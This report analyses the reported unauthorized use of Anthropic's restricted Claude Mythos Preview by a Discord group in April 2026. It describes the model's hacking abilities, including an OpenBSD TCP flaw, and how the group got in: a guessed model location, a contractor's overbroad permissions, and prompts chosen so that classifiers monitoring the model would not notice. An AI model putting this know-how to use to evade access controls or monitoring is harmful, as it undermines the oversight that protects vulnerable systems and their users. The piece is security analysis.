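# What the Discord Group Did with Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

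## Claude Mythos Preview and who was allowed to use it

In April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord channel reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that its developer, the US company Anthropic, had kept from the public because of its skill at hacking. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the episode on April 21. It reported that the group gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly since. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that the group still had access when Bloomberg's story ran. The members mounted no cyberattacks and used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays Bloomberg.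 The public record is thin. Bloomberg relied on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, and some documentation that its journalists viewed. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a contractor's systems and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, that it had found no evidence of impact on its core systems. Nearly all other published accounts repeat or interpret Bloomberg's reporting and Anthropic's statements.

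Mythos Preview is a general-purpose large language model that writes text and computer code. Outsiders first learned of it in March 2026, when Fortune reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally made public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24. In testing, the company found that the model could, with almost no human guidance, discover flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs that exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long document of test results released with the announcement, gives these abilities as the main reason for holding the model back, since attackers could use them to break into systems just as defenders could use them to find and repair flaws. The card also states that this decision was not required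 by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on the protections that dangerous models need.

Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work through a program called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. They are the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and Cisco, Apple and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access, so that they could scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. The terms allowed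 partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to offer similarly capable models widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

In April, Anthropic used automated classifiers to detect certain uses of Claude Mythos Preview. They covered uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms, riskier work that has some legitimate purposes, such as writing exploits, and everyday security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers did not block any of these uses, because Anthropic wanted trusted defenders to work unhindered. Preventing misuse therefore depended heavily on vetting users. If the same settings applied to the Discord group's access, a member's request for an attack program might have been flagged, but the classifiers would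 not have blocked it.

By June 2, Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations to the roughly 50 initial partners, who had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it moved the members into one tier of a broader program for qualifying security professionals.

### What the model could do

An attack on software usually needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the code, and an exploit, which is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day vulnerability is one unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of these within a few weeks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement.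 This is one reason to take unauthorized access seriously, since a stranger with the same model might find some of the same flaws before they were fixed.

The best-known find is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security and used in firewalls and other critical equipment. Computers that exchange data over TCP, a basic internet protocol, report which stretches of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Before updating the list, its code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could therefore send a start value about two billion positions away from the real data. At that distance, the 32-bit arithmetic that compares positions overflows, and the same value counts as both below the gap and above everything acknowledged. The system then deletes the only entry in its list, tries to attach a new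 entry to the deleted one, and crashes.

Anyone able to connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly, which can take down a network but does not give the attacker control of the computer. Mythos Preview found the flaw after a prompt that amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. A thousand runs over OpenBSD's code cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

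Earlier models could find software flaws but were poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. The system card describes conditions that make this figure less alarming. The model started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and it worked on a version of the software without the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Nearly all the successful runs relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had since patched. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

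Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. This anecdote gives no success rate, but it suggests that the Discord group would not have needed an expert to do damage.

The most familiar figure from outside Anthropic is the 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview identified in Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced fixes for them on April 21, the same day as the Bloomberg report. An earlier pass with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) broke the total down into 180 bugs of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug, not that anyone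 had a working attack. Mozilla's engineers rate bugs by the kind of crash they cause and generally do not build exploits to check. One such bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because each website runs in its own sandbox and an attacker has to chain several exploits to get out. Mozilla also had not seen any bugs that an elite human researcher could not have found.

The yield also depended a good deal on Mozilla's own tools and staff. Its engineers had built a system that ran many searches in parallel, tested each suspected flaw and removed duplicates, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A few people in a Discord channel could hardly have matched that, but they would not have needed to, because an attacker needs only enough flaws for one way in, while a defender tries to find them all.

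Testers outside the company also saw improvement, with limits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports an improvement over previous models, with a significant gain on multi-step simulated attacks. Other outside testers, whose results appear in the system card, had an early version attack a simulated corporate network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. It succeeded, which no other leading model had done. They judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own. The same version failed in a simulation of operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox.

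Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on how far Mythos Preview exceeded what anyone could already do with other models, and it reaches different conclusions for exploiting flaws and for finding them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a real jump in exploiting flaws. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into one index, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally capable, partly because several tests used an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Glasswing partners received.

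The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also spent heavily on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The results for curl, a heavily audited code library, support that possibility. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before, and Mythos Preview added one low-severity vulnerability along with four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and better judged which flaws were serious.

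The model would therefore have helped an intruder mainly by turning flaws into attacks, including flaws that were already known. Carlini and colleagues also had it write exploits for public vulnerabilities that many users had not yet patched, and there are always plenty of those. The model was months ahead of those that anyone could use, which is long enough to do harm. Epoch AI's warning that software makers would have to patch much faster applies to a world where such a model is widely available. A handful of users is a much smaller problem, unless one of them has a target in mind.

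### Hosted access and model weights

What an intruder can do also depends on the kind of access they gain. Glasswing partners had hosted access, which meant they sent prompts to a model running on its provider's servers and received its answers. They did this through Anthropic's interface or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They did not have the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model itself.

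Someone who gains unauthorized access to a hosted model can request anything a legitimate user can, including exploits, and keep the answers after the access ends. However, every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can record it, run classifiers over it and close the account. How much the provider can reconstruct later depends on how long it keeps the records. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a requirement to retain all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. A rival developer can also use hosted access to acquire a model's abilities indirectly, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has described attempts at this on a much larger scale than the activity of the Discord group, a few people making websites.

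Someone who has the weights can avoid nearly all of these controls. A thief with enough computing power could run the copy for as long as he liked, retrain it to drop its refusals, and leave nothing in the developer's usage logs. RAND, a US research organization, warned in a 2024 study that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The US government agency NTIA noted that when developers publish a model's weights, people can run it on their own hardware, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. Developers therefore guard against theft of the weights separately from misuse of a model in service. Anthropic made this distinction when it tightened its protections in May 2025, and the Mythos Preview system card says that systems handling the weights have significant additional security.

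According to published accounts, the Discord group reached a hosted model through a contractor's systems. Nothing reported suggests that the group obtained the model's weights. Anthropic could therefore cut off the group's access once it found the route, which it could not have done if the group had stolen the weights.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards pass requests flagged as cybersecurity-related to a weaker model. Glasswing partners could upgrade from Mythos Preview to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic later suspended and then restored access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

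## What a group member told and showed Bloomberg

Most of what Rachel Metz wrote about the group in the Bloomberg report came from one unnamed member. The source said the group had used Mythos Preview regularly since April 7 for tasks such as building simple websites, and had sent it no prompts related to cybersecurity. According to the source, the members were interested in playing around with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them", and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The source supported this account with screenshots and a live demonstration, which are fairly good evidence that someone without permission could use Mythos Preview in April, but much weaker evidence of what the group did with it.

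### The members and their channel

Discord is a chat service where people set up their own discussion groups, and outsiders cannot read private channels. This group's members look for information about unreleased AI models. According to Bloomberg, they use bots, programs that search automatically, to look for details that Anthropic and other developers have posted on unsecured websites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Developers often have to add a new model's name to web pages, documentation and software before they announce it, so a patient search can find a lot.

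Anthropic had recently made this hobby easier. A draft blog post revealed Mythos in March, and a few weeks before the Bloomberg story the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). No reporting connects the group to either discovery.

The group tried several ways to access Mythos Preview without permission before one worked, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026). The successful attempt relied partly on permissions one person held through contract work. Members also used internet search tools of a kind that cybersecurity researchers often use. Curiosity could explain the group's persistence.

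The only biographical detail in Bloomberg's account is that at least one person involved had done paid work evaluating Anthropic's models. Commentators' descriptions of the group instead suggest amateurs who stumbled on something. Daring Fireball called the members "rando hooligans", and This Week in Security's *april 26 2026 edition* (2026) called them "Discord nerds". Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) contrasted them with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

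Bloomberg reported that the handful of users were part of the channel, but not whether they were its only members. If there were other members, they may have watched the experiments or learned how to repeat them.

### What the screenshots and the demonstration can prove

Screenshots are weak evidence by themselves. Anyone can edit an image or change the text on a web page before capturing it, and the source chooses which screenshots the reporter sees. A live demonstration is harder to fake because the reporter watches the source send a prompt and get an answer. If the reporter chose the prompt, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance. The accounts that relay Bloomberg's report do not specify what the prompts were or who chose them.

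They also do not explain how Metz established that the answers came from Mythos Preview. The model giving its own name would be poor proof, because whoever writes the instructions a model receives before a conversation can tell it to use any name. The source had permission to use other Anthropic models, so they could have passed one off as Mythos Preview. That seems unlikely, because the source had little to gain from a hoax and could have lost their contract work over it. Anthropic also responded to Bloomberg by announcing an investigation and did not dispute that the model was the real one.

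If the demonstration was genuine, the source could use Mythos Preview when it took place, on or shortly before April 21. The demonstration does not show that access began on April 7 or that use was regular, although dated screenshots might support both claims. It also does not show that several people were involved, because one contractor working alone could have given the same demonstration. There is no particular reason to think the source invented the other members, but the evidence for their existence and number is the source's word and whatever the documentation showed.

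The claim that nobody sent a cybersecurity prompt is the hardest to support with this kind of evidence, because it covers everything that several people typed over two weeks. A screenshot of a harmless conversation or a demonstration of the model building a website doesn't rule out a harmful prompt in another conversation. Checking the claim would require fairly complete usage logs for every account the group used, which Anthropic or the contractor might have but a reporter normally would not.

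The source may have known about other members' prompts only from what those members chose to share. If all the members used one account, the source might have been able to read the whole history, but nothing published establishes whether they did.

Bloomberg cited one person, but some of the later coverage obscured this. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper carrying a Reuters story, kept Bloomberg's attribution to documentation and one person familiar with the matter. Tech Brew, however, wrote that the Discord group told Bloomberg when it got in. This Week in Security attributed the remark about not wreaking havoc to the members collectively, and eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* did the same with the screenshots and the demonstration. A reader of these summaries could easily think that several members had given matching accounts.

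### Whose access it was

At the start of the story, Metz described the source only as a person familiar with the matter, which could have meant a member, a friend of a member or someone at Anthropic. Later in the report, Metz wrote that the users' tactics relied in part on access that "the person" had through a job with one of Anthropic's outside contractors. The same sentence attributes this information to "the person", and the passage mentions no one else the phrase could refer to.

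Bloomberg later reports that the person has permission to use Anthropic's models and related software for evaluation work, and got it from a company for which they had done contract work evaluating those models. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. The most natural reading is again that the source who described the unauthorized access was also the contract worker whose permissions helped make it possible.

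Other journalists read Bloomberg's report the same way. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* describes the source as a group member who abused their own access as a contractor's employee, and attributes the screenshots and demonstration to a member. Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI* also reports that the source claimed to have permission to use Anthropic's evaluation technology. According to eWeek, TechCrunch reported that the group relied on the access of the person Bloomberg interviewed.

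A few accounts are vaguer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) refers to the credentials of a forum member who works for a contractor, and mentions Bloomberg's source separately without connecting the two. The Decoder and Quiroz-Gutierrez also mention a contractor among the members but say no more about that person. None of them contradicts the closer reading. But all of these journalists worked from the same Bloomberg story, so their agreement shows that its wording is fairly clear and adds no new evidence about the person.

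If this reading is right, the only witness to the group's harmless behavior was probably the person with the most to lose if it had been harmful. Someone who lets friends use a restricted model may lose their work and could face legal trouble, and the consequences would be much worse if one of the friends had asked for a working attack on a bank. The source's request for anonymity suggests they had these consequences in mind, but anonymity would not necessarily have protected them from Anthropic, which could compare a list of contractors with evaluation permissions against its logs.

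That last point also gives some reason to believe the source, since a person who expects Anthropic to examine its records takes a risk by lying about what they show. The risk is modest, though, because Anthropic might not have kept complete records, might not be able to tell the members apart, or might never publish what it found.

The source also admitted several unflattering things. By this account, the group used a contractor's permissions for an unintended purpose, drew on details from another company's data breach, tried to avoid being noticed and had access to more than one unreleased model. These admissions make the account as a whole more believable, because someone making up a story simply to look good would have left most of them out. They lend less support to the denial of any hacking, because a person who had done something worse might also confess to the smaller offense and deny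 the larger one.

### Why the group built websites

Building a simple website is a common way to try a new model. The user describes a page, the model writes the code, and anyone can quickly see whether the result works and looks good. People who like trying unreleased models might well do this first. Gizmodo called the activity "vibe coding tests", which means asking a model for software in plain language and judging the software mainly by using it.

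Bloomberg also reports that the group preferred such tasks "in an attempt to avoid detection by Anthropic". SiliconANGLE repeats this explanation, but The Decoder's short summary describes the websites as harmless tests and leaves it out, which makes the group sound more innocent than it does in Bloomberg's report.

The strategy made sense because a single request to find a bug could have drawn attention to the account, if Anthropic's classifiers covered the route the group used. A request for a web page would have looked much like an ordinary test prompt from a contractor's staff evaluating the model. It is unclear whether the members knew how Anthropic monitored the model, but even without the details they could have guessed that hacking requests were the most likely to get them caught.

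The members' wish to avoid detection makes the claim that they stayed away from cybersecurity somewhat easier to believe, because it gave them a selfish reason to do so even if they had no moral objection to such work. But it also makes their conduct much weaker evidence of their intentions, because people who were interested in hacking and wanted to keep their access for later would also have spent the two weeks building simple websites.

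The source's decision to talk to a reporter is better evidence of intent. Someone planning a serious attack with Mythos Preview would want to hide the access from Anthropic for as long as possible. Showing it to Bloomberg made an investigation almost certain and put the access at risk. That is hard to reconcile with a criminal plan, at least on the source's part. Other members may have had other aims, and nothing reported indicates whether they agreed to the disclosure or knew about it beforehand.

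Recognition is another possible motive. Tim Mackey, who works on software supply chain risk at the security company Black Duck Software, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's publicity for Mythos was effectively a challenge. He compared it to capture the flag, a hacking contest in which players prove they have broken into a system by retrieving something hidden there. Someone who saw the model that way could use a demonstration to a journalist as proof of getting in. Mackey did not claim to know the members, so this is only a guess about them, but it would explain why they tried to get in so early and were willing to show their access. A desire for recognition would also give the source a reason to exaggerate how much the group could reach.

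Summaries of Bloomberg's report differ on what the group avoided doing. Bloomberg's source said that the members had not run any prompts related to cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez and The Decoder report that they had not used the model for cyberattacks, while SiliconANGLE says they had avoided offensive tasks. Bloomberg's version is a much stronger claim than the others, because a member who asked Mythos Preview to check their own website for flaws would have sent a cybersecurity prompt without attacking anyone.

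It would be a little surprising if no one in the group had tried a cybersecurity prompt. Their hobby was trying new models, and this one was best known for finding and exploiting software flaws. They must have been strongly tempted to test that skill, even once and on a harmless target, though fear of detection may have stopped them. But if the source was wrong or untruthful about one such prompt, that would not mean the group had attacked anyone. The claim that the members did not use the model for attacks is therefore more likely to be true than the claim that they never asked it about security.

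### Other unreleased models

The source told Bloomberg that the group also had access to "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". If true, this may be more serious for Anthropic than the use of Mythos Preview alone, because it would suggest a general weakness in how the company restricted access to unreleased models. That would be harder to fix than a gap found through one lucky guess on launch day.

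There is little published support for this claim. The accounts of Bloomberg's report do not include the other models' names, their number or the dates anyone used them. They describe the live demonstration as one of Mythos and do not indicate that the source showed Metz anything else. Anthropic's statement to Bloomberg refers to a report of unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview and neither confirms nor denies the wider claim.

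The claim is still plausible. The source had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work, and companies often want outside evaluators to test a model before its release, so the source may have been entitled to use some unreleased models. That permission would not have extended to a group of friends. The source's phrase could cover anything from one contractor sharing models they were already allowed to test, which would be a breach of trust, to several people freely exploring systems that none of them should have been able to open, which would be a much larger failure of access control.

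"Unreleased" is also vague. It could mean an early version of a model that was released to the public a week later, an experiment that Anthropic had abandoned, or something as sensitive as Mythos Preview. Without the models' names, there is no way to tell how much they would have added to what the members could already do with public ones.

The claim nonetheless became firmer as others repeated it. SiliconANGLE wrote that the source "claimed" this access. Daring Fireball quoted a passage from The Verge saying that, according to Bloomberg, the group had accessed the other models, then added in its own words that the members regularly did so. Bloomberg's source had claimed access, but nothing in the reported account establishes how often anyone used it.

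### Identities and later statements

Nobody has publicly identified the group's members, and their exact number, their ages and the countries they live in are unknown. People have circulated guesses online about who they were, but without evidence. A wrong guess could harm someone who had nothing to do with the episode, and Bloomberg's description, a contract worker who evaluates Anthropic's models, could fit many people.

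It is also unknown whether the members shared their access. Because the model was hosted, they could have done so without copying any large files. A member could have given others the model's location and working credentials, or entered friends' prompts and sent back the answers. Those prompts would appear in Anthropic's logs as the member's own. The source described a handful of users, which suggests that access stayed within a small group, but the source would have known about other members' sharing only if they mentioned it.

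No member appears to have given another interview or made a public statement since April, so the account Metz published is still the only one from inside the group. No second member has confirmed or corrected it, or described what the others were doing.

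## How the group reached the model

The group reached Mythos Preview through a genuine account that came with the contract worker's permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. The source told Bloomberg that the group found the model by making "an educated guess about the model's online location", based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said a recent data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had revealed that format.

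Anthropic's brief statement about a vendor environment is consistent with the first part of this account, though it does not mention anyone's permissions. The second part is harder to confirm. Mercor did suffer a breach, but only the source has connected it to Mythos Preview.

### The guess and the Mercor breach

Software that sends prompts to a hosted model has to specify the model and its online location. Companies tend to name both according to a pattern, and a person who has seen several of the names can often predict the next one. The name Mythos had been public since March, so someone who knew the pattern may have had little left to guess. Kyars (2026), in the blog essay *Mythos*, reports finding no credible public source that gives the model's actual location.

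Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI companies. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic among Mercor's customers, so some of the company's files could well have contained the names of Anthropic models.

The breach began with LiteLLM, a free tool that many developers use to connect their software to AI services. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two tampered versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious code searched a victim's systems for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. LiteLLM believes the attacker got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because the attacker tampers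 with a product that the real targets install themselves.

Mercor was one of those targets. It publicly confirmed the incident around April 1, and SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) described it as the first organization to officially acknowledge being hit by the campaign. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, states that the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between March 24 and 30, and that the intruder downloaded data.

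It is less clear what the intruder took. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* put the gang's claim at hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor's spokesperson did not answer questions about the claims, and Nolan noted that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data.

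Even less has been reported about which Anthropic information leaked. Nolan mentions only unconfirmed reports that information about customers' secret AI projects might have leaked. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), drawing on Wired's reporting, describes the material at risk as AI companies' training strategies and their methods of selecting and labeling data. Neither article mentions how Anthropic names or locates its models. Anthropic declined to comment on the Mercor breach, according to a news report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted.

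Mercor completed its investigation in June with help from outside firms, including Google's Mandiant. Mercor (2026) said the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It also told each customer what it had found about their information, so Anthropic probably knows whether its naming format was in the stolen files. Mercor's public statement mentions neither Anthropic nor Mythos.

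Mercor had commercial reasons to play down the damage. It was facing several lawsuits, and Meta had ended its work with the company after the incident, as teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reported. Even if "very limited" is accurate, the source could be right, because a naming format might fit in a line or two of text.

The dates also fit. The intruder's access to Mercor ended eight days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by April 2 Lapsus$ had published samples of what it said was the stolen data. Nobody has reported how the format reached a Discord channel. Members might have looked through stolen files or read a description that someone else posted.

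The group might also not have needed Mercor's data. The contract worker had evaluated Anthropic's models and could have learned the format on the job, and the group's bots were already searching public websites for such details. A person who had used confidential knowledge from work might prefer to credit a well-known breach. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the Mercor connection as settled.

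Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* states as fact that "Anthropic was breached because of a breach at Mercor", and traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM. Mercor has confirmed the link to LiteLLM, but the link from Mercor to Mythos Preview depends on one anonymous person's account. The article also says the contract worker shared the model with colleagues, whereas Bloomberg described the users as members of a Discord channel.

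### Why the permissions mattered more

Knowing a restricted model's location should not be enough to use it. When a request arrives, a well-designed service checks whose account it comes from (authentication) and then whether that account may use the particular model (authorization). The group knew what to request because it had guessed the location, and the contract worker's account would have passed authentication. Authorization should still have stopped anyone without clearance for Mythos Preview.

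Kyars compares the account to a key to a building and the naming format to a map of its rooms. The naming format was useful only because the account also gave access to the restricted model. The model's location was unlikely to stay secret for long, since around 50 organizations were starting to use the model and many of their staff would presumably have learned it. Knowing the location should not have let anyone use the model without an account, and someone with the right account could have found the location in several ways.

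Nobody has disclosed why the account worked. Kyars infers that the permission was tied too loosely to the evaluation account, or to the vendor environment as a whole, so it covered any model the user could find. Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, gave a similar explanation in Underhill's (2026) *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, saying that the users had reportedly got in just by changing a model name. Their explanation is plausible, but neither claims inside knowledge, and both seem to be reasoning from the published reports.

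Permissions this broad exist because they are convenient. LiteLLM's software also lets companies control which models their staff can use, and it offers a "wildcard" permission that covers every model from a given developer. In February, according to an incident report from LiteLLM (2026), a bug made the software refuse requests for a newly added Anthropic model from accounts with this permission. LiteLLM rated the fault high-severity, since the permission was supposed to include new models automatically. Including them automatically is sensible for models on general sale, but it would be dangerous in a system that also contained a restricted model. Nothing connects LiteLLM's access controls to how the group reached the model.

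Anthropic may instead have cleared the contractor's company to test Mythos Preview, and the company may have given all its evaluators the same permissions when only a few were assigned to the model. The account would then have worked as configured, and the mistake would have been giving too many people permission. The contractor is less likely to have been assigned to the model individually, because an evaluator with that assignment would hardly have needed to guess where it was.

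The person may also have kept their permissions after the contract work ended, which would mean that someone had failed to close the account. Bloomberg reported that the person "has permission" to use Anthropic's models but has "performed" contract work, which doesn't make clear whether the work was still going on. The Next Web describes the person as currently employed at a contractor.

If the account could open a model its holder had not been cleared for, Project Glasswing's list of approved organizations did not cover everyone who could use Mythos Preview. Other evaluators with similar accounts might also have been able to open it if they had known where to find it. The same loose permission could also have covered other models, which makes the source's claim about "a slew" of unreleased ones easier to believe.

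To fix the problem, Anthropic or its contractor would have had to grant each person access to each model individually. Changing the naming format would not have been enough, because someone would eventually have worked out the new one. Even individual permissions would not stop an evaluator with proper clearance from letting friends use the account. To catch that, a company has to monitor how people use their accounts as well as which models they can open.

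David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that something like this "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His warning about large access programs is fair, but the permissions reportedly came from evaluation work, and no published account places the contract worker at a Glasswing partner. Anthropic could have been exposed in this way even with only one partner, if it still used outside evaluators.

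The contractor's identity is not public either. Bloomberg may have withheld the name because publishing it while the access still worked would have shown others where to look. eWeek, citing the Australian Financial Review, reported that it was unclear which vendor was involved. Nothing published identifies the contractor as Mercor, which does related work and appears in the same Bloomberg story. Bloomberg mentioned Mercor only as the place where the naming details came from.

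Unnamed people told Techopedia that the activity appeared linked to an external development platform rather than Anthropic's production API systems, which serve its ordinary customers. If so, the controls on those customers may not have applied there. The description does not make clear who ran the platform or who decided which models each account could use.

Who set the permissions on evaluators' accounts matters for deciding who was at fault. The Next Web argues that the group exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and a vendor's controls, and calls the episode as much a failure of vendor security as of model governance. This may be right. But if Anthropic set the permissions, it would bear most of the responsibility, and if the contractor set them, Anthropic would still have chosen to make Mythos Preview reachable from the contractor's systems.

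Neither Anthropic nor the contractor appears to have published an analysis of how the group reached the model. Companies sometimes do publish such analyses. LiteLLM published one within two days when an attacker compromised its releases again in October 2026, in an incident unrelated to the Mythos access.

### What to call it

Bloomberg reported plainly that unauthorized users had accessed the model. Other outlets were less careful. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* called it a breach, a compromise and a hack within a few sentences, though these words imply different things about what went wrong.

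Calling the access a "hack" is defensible, but the word makes the members sound more skilled than they needed to be. People usually take it to mean defeating a technical defense, for instance by exploiting a software flaw. Underhill wrote that the members had not exploited a traditional software vulnerability, and no published account contradicts this. However, security engineers count a missing permission check as a vulnerability, and if there was one here, the group took advantage of it.

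The Decoder and Tom's Hardware both used the word "breach", which is accurate if it means only that people got past a restriction. Many readers will take it to mean a data breach, in which an intruder copies private information, as happened at Mercor. Nobody has reported that the group took files from Anthropic or its contractor.

"Leak" is the least accurate term. According to the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, the users leaked the model, but they did not publish it, and there is no report that they passed it on. Anthropic's accident in March was a leak in the ordinary sense, because the company had left documents in a publicly accessible data store. According to Fortune (2026), they included details of an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anyone who found the store could read the documents, whereas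 the group still needed a working account.

The group's method is probably best described as misuse of valid access, though the access was only partly valid. The account was genuine, and its holder was entitled to use it for evaluation work, but probably not to use Mythos Preview. The other members were not entitled to use the account. "Unauthorized access through a contractor's permissions" is a clumsier description, but it avoids implying that the whole group had some right to use the model.

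## Anthropic's statements and how long access lasted

On April 21 and 22, Anthropic told several news organizations that it was investigating the group's access and had so far found no effects on its own systems. It gave no dates and did not describe what anyone had done with the model. The best estimate is that access lasted about two weeks, from April 7 until around the time of Bloomberg's report on April 21. But the start date comes from a member of the group, and nobody has published an end date.

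### What Anthropic said

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments", a sentence most outlets quote. Anthropic gave the statement to the news agency AFP on April 21, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, and to PYMNTS the next day for *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic added that it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor environment or affected its own systems.

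The versions in CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* and by AFP add that Anthropic works with a small number of outside vendors to develop its models. This fits what Bloomberg's source said about having evaluated models for a contractor.

Anthropic's carefully worded statement confirmed that the company was investigating a claim, but not that the claim was true. Some coverage lost this distinction. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic was investigating "unauthorized access", and CBS News wrote that the company had detected no breaches outside its vendor environment, which readers could easily take as an admission of a breach inside it. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* paraphrases the statement with the more cautious phrase "reported activity". Still, if Anthropic had found the claim false, it would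 have had strong reason to announce that, and it is not known to have done so.

The reassuring part of Anthropic's statement is weaker than it looks. Anthropic made it within about a day of Bloomberg's report, when its staff may have examined only some of the relevant records. It is also unclear what the company meant by its own systems. Any prompt that got an answer must have reached the servers running the model, whether Anthropic's or a cloud provider's. Anthropic presumably meant that nobody had broken into its internal networks or the systems holding the model's weights. The Next Web's phrase "core systems" is closer to that meaning.

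Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* attributes nearly identical assurances to unnamed people familiar with the matter. These people may have been relaying the company's position, so their assurances add little to it.

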